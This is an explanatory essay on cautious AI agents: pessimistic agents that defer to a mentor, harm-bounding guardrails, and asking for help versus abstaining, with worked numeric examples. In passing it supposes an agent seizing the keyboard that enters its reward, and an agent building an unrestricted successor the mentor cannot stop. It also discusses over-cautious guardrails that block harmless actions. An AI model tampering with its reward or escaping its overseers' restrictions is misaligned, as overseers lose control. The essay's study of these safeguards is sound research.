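*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges its plans by the worst case over its most probable models of the world and can defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. The designer decides how much of the agent's belief those models have to cover.

Suppose an agent has three models of what a button does, and deferring is worth 0.

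| Probability of the model | Value of pressing |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | −20 |

An agent that averages over its models expects 0.90 + 0.04 − 0.40 = 0.54 from pressing, so it presses. A pessimistic agent whose models must cover 95% of its belief needs only the top two, which together cover 98%. Its worst case is 0.5, so it presses too. If the models must cover 99%, the agent has to include the third, so its worst case falls to −20 and it defers.

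The 99% pessimist isn't obviously right. Averaging already takes the disaster into account, and an averaging agent would also defer if the loss were greater than 47. The 95% pessimist would still press if the loss were a million, because it ignores the third model. So a pessimist of this kind can be more reckless than a Bayesian.

The best argument for the extra caution is that the 2% may be wrong. If the other two models keep their relative weights, an agent that averages over the models will press only if the probability of disaster is below about 4.6%. If it assigned 2% when its evidence supported 5%, it would press by mistake. An agent that could survive a few bad presses would soon correct the probability, but with a trap the correction comes too late.

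The rule's result also depends on how the designer divides up the models. Suppose the designer splits the model with a probability of 0.90 into 90 slightly different models with a probability of 0.01 each. The disaster model is then the second most probable, so even an agent that only has to consider enough models to cover half of its belief includes it and defers.

### How the pessimist decides

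Cohen and Hutter's full agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models and another over a countable set of policies that the mentor might be following. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule, and updates its beliefs about the mentor from the actions the mentor has chosen so far.
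2. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. Call that reward Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward X that the mentor would earn if both were correct.
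5. It defers if Y is 0, or if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number Z. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

For example, suppose X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent defers if Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might do much better. In the button example, −20 would become 0 on this scale, so a 99% pessimist whose only option is to press the button would always defer.

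Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

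This result compares the two policies from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't show that the agent avoids traps, which requires a separate theorem. If the agent has already ruined everything, the mentor couldn't do any better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes this criticism of several earlier guarantees, including those of Cohen and Hutter.

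### Why pessimists respect precedent

That theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program with limited time and memory could recognize from the agent's history. The designers don't need to know how to describe it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is the ratio of a modified copy's prior probability to w. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, after which it predicts that every reward is 0.

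Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the copy from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that starts by causing E has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses another plan if one has a better worst case, and otherwise defers. So if the mentor never causes a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

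This can require extreme pessimism. Suppose w is 0.01 and the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description. If describing E takes 20 bits, c is about one in a million. The theorem then guarantees a 99% chance of avoiding E only if 1 − β is at most about one in ten billion. Letting the mentor act alone for a while could help, because the observations might raise the probability of the true model from 0.01 to, say, 0.5. The agent could then ignore 50 times as much of its belief, but that is still only about one part in 200 million.

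Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimist to outperform a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They offer this argument informally, and it may well be right. But in the example above, the theorem guarantees nothing for a 99% pessimist. An agent pessimistic enough for the guarantee to apply would have to consider far less probable models, and might have much more trouble improving on the mentor.

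The theorem doesn't require a definition of disaster, but the drawback is that it applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad. The agent will probably not try a new treatment or cause a new disaster before the mentor does. Once the mentor has caused a harmful event, the theorem no longer applies to it, so the agent may cause it again.

A less obvious trap involves the reward. Suppose a person types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward depends on whatever number someone enters, and in another, it depends on how satisfied the person is. A Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that included both models would expect little reward from doing so, because in the worst case the reward depends on the person's satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal too.

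### What Cohen and Kosoy disagreed about

When Kosoy and Appel published their introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Cohen commented that he had been thinking along very similar lines. After reading some of his paper, Kosoy replied that the projects were very different. Cohen used pessimism to avoid traps but assumed realizability, which means that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism does not make that assumption and, at least to a first approximation, has nothing to do with traps.

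Cohen agreed that his results assumed realizability and that some of them were about traps. But he thought his rule for choosing actions looked much the same as Kosoy's, so the two of them were proving very different things about similar objects. Kosoy accepted that both approaches used maximin and that there might be a way to combine them.

The rules differ in where they take the minimum. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes it over separate hypotheses and uses their probabilities only to decide which ones to include. An infra-Bayesian agent would average over the three models and press the button, unless the models were completions of a single incomplete hypothesis, in which case it would take the minimum over them.

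Kosoy's objection about realizability is hard to avoid. Cohen and Hutter point out that their set of models could contain every computable world, which would make the realizability assumption almost harmless, but then nobody could run the agent. An agent that people could run might meet a trap that none of its models describes.

### Putting a cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning more narrowly, to guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's proposed actions and block any whose estimated chance of harm is too high. It compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. In a vote, the other members could override that member's warning, so it is safer to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

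To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true chance of harm at every step. This holds even if the agent's own choices affect what data it sees.

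In the button example, suppose harm is certain under the third model and impossible under the others, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of harm. Averaging the models' estimates gives a 2% chance of harm, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the press. A cautious guardrail with α = 0.01 keeps the third model, estimates the chance of harm at 100% and blocks the press. With α = 0.05, it drops that model and estimates the chance of harm at zero, a less cautious estimate than the average.

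Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a game in which an agent has up to 25 turns with ten slot machines. A hidden string of ten bits determines each machine's average payoff, and the actual payoffs vary randomly around that average. The agent aims for high payoffs, but if a payoff exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends.

| Guardrail | What happened over 10,000 games |
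|---|---|
| Cautious, α near 0 | Blocked almost every action, so few explosions and little reward |
| Cautious, middling α | About the same as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so frequent explosions |
| Average over theories | No explosions with a strict limit on harm, frequent explosions with a looser one |

The very cautious guardrail kept rewards low even when the permitted chance of harm was higher, because it tended to overestimate the danger. The averaging guardrail generally earned less than one given the hidden string, so some of the lost reward came from missing information rather than pessimism. But a loose limit on the chance of harm is dangerous even with perfect information. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent has about a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns.

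There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start. The theorem guarantees 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail blocks almost everything when α is that close to zero. For larger values of α, the estimates were often still high enough overall, but they usually understated the harm from actions with a true 50% chance of harm. This experiment gives little reason to prefer a moderately cautious bound to an average.

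Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data while wrongly predicting that a harmless action is harmful, and there is no bound on how much these theories hold the agent back. The researchers suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behavior.

Their bounds also require the true theory to have positive prior probability. In their example of what can happen otherwise, a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive prior probability say that it favors heads or that it favors tails by the same amount. The agent's belief then swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads is the harmful result, the guardrail will sometimes underestimate the danger, however small α is. They hope to remove the requirement of a positive prior on the true theory by using theories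 that explain only part of the data, which would bring their work much closer to Kosoy's.

### How much does the mentor have to do?

An agent may not need a model of the whole world to know when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that a mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, reusing the answer raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L · d, where L is a constant.

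Small risks can add up. If L is 0.01 and every new situation is 0.1 away from a familiar one, each step might add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. An agent expected to run longer therefore needs closer matches before it acts on its own, but it must not ask for help so often that it saves the mentor little work.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm that asks a mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes are fatal. As the agent's lifetime grows, its rate of asking for help and its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, both approach zero.

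The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also want to earn high rewards in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. Over T steps, the bound on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, and ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps. With ten dimensions, it takes 10^22 steps to fall that far. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

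Kosoy worked on traps before she developed infra-Bayesianism, so her decision to set them aside there doesn't mean she thought they were unimportant. According to Plaut and colleagues, her 2019 paper showed that an agent with a finite list of hypotheses can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

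All these agents rely on the mentor being safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that lets a mentor take over when it expects trouble. Its guarantee requires that no mentor ever causes the bad event, which may be hard to avoid for a mentor who takes over halfway through someone else's plan. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and the mentor might intervene too late to stop it.

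### When there is no mentor

If nobody is available to help, doing nothing might still be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that can either act, for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the possible loss, or abstain, for a reward of exactly 0. It can try acting in situations similar to ones it knows and abstain elsewhere. But if every situation is far from any it knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining. It must then either miss the gains from acting forever or risk a loss it can't recover from.

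Some guardrails depend heavily on refusal being safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one that would raise a warning if an action could plausibly cause harm under any reasonable interpretation of its safety goals. This is sensible if someone can block the action without causing harm, but midway through surgery, blocking every risky action could kill the patient.

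*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an agent's safe set as the states from which it could still avoid harm if it acted as well as possible. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car is in the safe set, but it must brake soon to avoid a collision. If the obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the car is outside the set because it would collide even if it braked immediately. Refusing to choose an action would be dangerous in both cases.

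A guardrail can take this into account by comparing an action with abstaining. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes one that withholds any prediction that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold a prediction that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, which increases the log-odds by about 2.3. It would allow one that raised the chance from 10% to 12%, because the log-odds increase by only about 0.2, even though the chance of harm rises by 2 percentage points rather than 0.9. The paper acknowledges that when abstaining is itself risky, choosing the threshold requires a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

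The button example shows what happens when there is no safe default. Suppose the mentor has left, and the agent has to press the button or wait. Under the model with a probability of 0.08, the machine overheats if nobody presses the button, and waiting is worth −30. Under the other two models, waiting is worth 0. The 99% pessimist presses, because its worst case is −20 for pressing and −30 for waiting. If overheating were worth −20 instead, the worst cases would be equal, and the pessimist would have no reason to prefer either choice. An averaging agent would still press, because it expects 0.54 from pressing and −1.6 from waiting. To break the tie, the pessimist would need to use the probabilities whose uncertainty made caution attractive.
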